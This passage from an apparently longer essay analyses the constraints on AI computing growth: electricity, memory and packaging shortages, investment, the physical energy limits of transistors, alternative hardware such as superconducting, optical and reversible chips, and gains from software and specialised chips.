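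### Power, memory and money

Pilz and colleagues think electricity will be the main obstacle. If the trends they describe continue, the leading machine of 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They consider a 2-gigawatt machine in 2028 feasible, but they know of no industrial site that uses several gigawatts. Permits, equipment and local opposition could cause delays.

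Companies can get round the limit at one site by spreading a training run over several, as Google reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. But this doesn't reduce the total demand for power. Epoch AI says AI computing already uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state. If the figure is 30 gigawatts and it doubled every year, it would match the combined average output of all US power stations in about four years.

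In 2025 and 2026, however, the tightest shortages were of the components inside chips. An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of fast memory and a package that joins them closely enough for data to move quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a shortage of packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by a shortage of memory that Epoch AI expects to last through 2027. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all the world's supply of this memory in the second half of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 per cent of their chips' component costs in early 2024 to 63 per cent at the end of 2025.

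Processors may be the next bottleneck. The same four companies used only about 11 per cent of the most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers. As their new chips move to the 3-nanometre process, the companies will need a larger share.

Memory speed also limits how much of a chip's arithmetic capacity is usable. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or almost 300 for each byte it can read from memory. A network writing a reply does only about one operation for each byte it reads, so a chip serving a single conversation would use about 0.3 per cent of its arithmetic capacity. Companies avoid most of this waste by serving many conversations at once.

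In older data, the gap between chips' arithmetic speed and their memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, was widening. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that bandwidth doubled only about every four years. Arithmetic speed doubled much faster, according to Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (2024). Chipmakers have since put more effort into memory. The total bandwidth of the AI chips they ship has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, although much of that comes from shipping more chips.

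Money is the third constraint. According to Epoch AI, American investment in data centres, computers and networks was 1.4 per cent of gross domestic product in early 2026, up from 0.7 per cent before the AI boom. If that share grew 1.9-fold a year, as fast as the cost of the leading machines, it would reach about 18 per cent in four years, roughly the share that all private investment in the United States makes up now. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies would then have to borrow or draw on savings to keep increasing their spending.

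Electricity is still cheap compared with the chips. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that the electricity to run an H100 for five years would cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price at the time. Companies can easily afford the electricity, but they struggle to get enough of it at one place and time.

### When will growth slow?

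Growth in total computing speed has already slowed by one measure. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. The data also showed signs of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The companies that train the largest models have increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while its power capacity tripled. Such companies can outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but only until they have most of them. In Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You called a tenfold yearly increase in capacity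 unrealistic and a fivefold one ambitious.

Demand for computing power seems to be growing faster than supply. In May 2026 Epoch AI argued that if trends continued, a shortage was probably near, especially for AI systems that work through long tasks. A shortage would raise prices and encourage chipmakers to build more factories. In the meantime it would leave less capacity for training, because companies use the same chips to serve customers.

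The philosopher Toby Ord is more doubtful about the benefits of extra computation. He argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successes and failures, brings small gains for each extra unit of computation. Developers could quickly increase the computation used for it only because they had started with so little. Once it makes up a large part of the training budget, each further tenfold increase raises the total bill nearly tenfold. If the gains are as small as he thinks, buyers may lose interest before factories or power stations reach their limits.

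These views differ less than they seem to. Pilz and colleagues expect trouble with power before 2030, Epoch AI sees shortages already, and Ord questions whether the next increase is worth buying. None of them has shown that growth of 2.5-fold a year can last through the 2030s, and the electricity and share of national income it would require make it very unlikely.

### The energy of one operation

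Once spending and power stop growing, total speed can rise only if each operation takes less energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM worked out a minimum for one kind of step. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the surroundings have to take up the disorder that the bit loses, as heat. The smallest possible amount is

energy = k × temperature × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit.

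Nvidia's B200, which followed the H100, does about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second on 1,000 watts. Each operation therefore uses 4.4 × 10^−13 joules, or about 150 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit.

But one operation erases many bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors. Multiplying numbers four times as long takes about 16 times as many, or 4,800. In a typical chip about a tenth of the transistors switch in any cycle, which gives 480 switches. If each switch erases one bit, the minimum for the operation is

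480 × 2.9 × 10^−21 ≈ 1.4 × 10^−18 joules

and the B200 uses about 300,000 times that. A bit that held only the minimum energy would also flip at random from the heat around it. Ho and colleagues think reliable storage needs 10 to 100 times more, which reduces the gap to somewhere between 3,000 and 30,000.

Wires take up much of what remains, so Ho and colleagues add up two terms:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

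They gave each quantity a range and drew values from these ranges at random many times. The voltage, for example, runs from 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today, and the number of switches from 30 to 3,000. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, or 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit ones. The 16-bit figure is about 207 times what the H100 achieves and 130 times what the B200 does.

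If efficiency keeps improving 1.34-fold a year, chips will reach this limit around 2040, about 18 years after the H100 came out in 2022. The estimate of the limit has a standard deviation of a factor of five, so there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the limit lies between 40 and 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. At the same rate of improvement, chips would reach a limit in that range between 2035 and 2046.

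The central estimate also assumes that transistors will shrink much more than the industry expects. Ho and colleagues allow gates to end up anywhere from 2.5 to 38 nanometres apart, and calculate wire lengths from that spacing. The 2022 industry roadmap projects a spacing of 38 nanometres in 2037, with an operating voltage of 0.6 V and no improvement in wire capacitance. With those figures and 300 wires per operation, the second term alone limits chips to about 11 times the H100's efficiency, which they would reach around 2030. A circuit that charged only 30 wires per operation would raise the limit back to about 110 times.

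The difference between these limits matters a great deal for an old network design. If the LSTM curve of Gundlach and colleagues continued to Llama's scale, an LSTM would need about 3 × 10^30 FLOP to match Llama. B200 chips running at peak speed would use about 370 terawatt-hours for this, roughly as much electricity as the United States generates in a month. Chips at Ho and colleagues' central limit would use less than 3 terawatt-hours, or about four months of power for a one-gigawatt site. Real training runs reach only about 40 per cent of peak speed, so the energy used would probably be higher in both cases.

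### Other kinds of hardware

Ho and colleagues' limit applies to ordinary digital transistors, which turn nearly all the energy of each switch into heat. Engineers have tried several ways to get around this limit, and some would also raise serial speed, which a recurrent network needs most.

Cooling the chip is the simplest option, because a cold transistor leaks less and can work at a lower voltage. In liquid nitrogen, at 77 kelvin, raising an ideal transistor's threshold voltage by about 15 millivolts cuts leakage tenfold, compared with about 60 millivolts at room temperature. ETA Systems, an American company, sold supercomputers in the late 1980s whose processors sat in liquid nitrogen and ran about twice as fast as they did at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator needs 2.9 watts to remove one watt of heat at 77 kelvin, and real ones need several times more. Cooling can therefore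 raise clock speed modestly for users who can afford the extra electricity.

Superconducting circuits could cut steps that now take nanoseconds to a small fraction of that time. Their switches, called Josephson junctions, work in a few trillionths of a second and produce very little heat. In 1999, researchers in New York State ran a very small such circuit at 770 GHz, and Japanese groups later ran simple processors at tens of gigahertz.

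The largest demonstrations are tiny, though. A processor that Christopher Ayala and colleagues at Yokohama National University described in 2020 had about 20,000 junctions and handled four bits at a time, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors. They designed it for low energy use more than speed, and estimated that its circuits would use about 80 times less energy than modern transistors, even counting the refrigerator that keeps them at about 4 kelvin. Nobody has built a superconducting memory nearly large enough to hold the weights of a large language model. A processor that had to fetch the weights from ordinary memory outside the refrigerator would spend most of its time waiting for them.

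Light already carries data between chips in large data centres, and it can also do arithmetic. Dimming a beam to a set fraction of its brightness, for example, multiplies the number it carries by that fraction. In 2025 the company Lightmatter described a processor that used light to run several ordinary neural networks. It did about 65 trillion 16-bit operations a second on roughly 80 watts. That is 0.8 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100. Converting numbers into light and back uses much of the energy. Using light also does little to reduce the delay between distant chips, since light travels only 16 centimetres in one cycle of an H100.

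Reversible computing aims to avoid Landauer's bound, which applies only when a computer erases information. Charles Bennett of IBM showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation without erasing anything if it keeps its intermediate results and later runs backwards to clear them. The circuit then has to recover the charge from each wire instead of letting it drain away. Vaire Computing, a start-up, reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered part of the energy in some simple circuits. The energy lost at each step is proportional to how fast the charge moves, so these circuits save the most energy when they run slowly. That would suit a transformer much better than an Elman network, because a transformer can use more chips to make up for slower ones.

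None of these technologies has trained a large language model. Even if one of them works, getting from thousands of switches to billions will probably take many years.

### Better software and specialised chips

Charles Leiserson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 2020 that computers could still get much faster after transistors stopped shrinking, because most software wastes most of the hardware's capacity. They multiplied two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers on one 18-core machine. A simple Python program took about seven hours. Rewriting it in C, a language closer to the hardware, made it 47 times faster. They then divided the work among the cores, arranged it to suit the caches and used the processor's special instructions. The final version took 0.41 seconds, more than 60,000 times faster than the Python version.

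Gains of this size are possible only where the software starts out inefficient. Neural networks spend most of their time on this kind of multiplication, which engineers have been tuning for years. If large training runs reach 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed, perfect software could make them at most 2.5 times faster.

Leiserson and colleagues also expected gains from chips designed for one kind of work. Many of these gains have already happened too. Epoch AI found that the raw speed of AI processors grew only about 20 per cent a year, and that the rest of the growth came from lower precision and special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. Ho and colleagues' figures suggest how much more specialisation could add. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it can do in a cycle. If a third of those transistors are there for these operations, the chip uses about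 ten times as many as the bare multiplier needs. A more specialised chip could reduce that overhead somewhat, but it would suit fewer network designs.

Specialised chips could do more for a recurrent network, because hardly anyone has designed chips for one. Cerebras, an American company, sells a processor the size of a whole wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory next to its arithmetic units. At two bytes per weight, that memory would hold an Elman network of 22 billion weights, and the network could run each step without the delay of fetching weights from separate memory chips.
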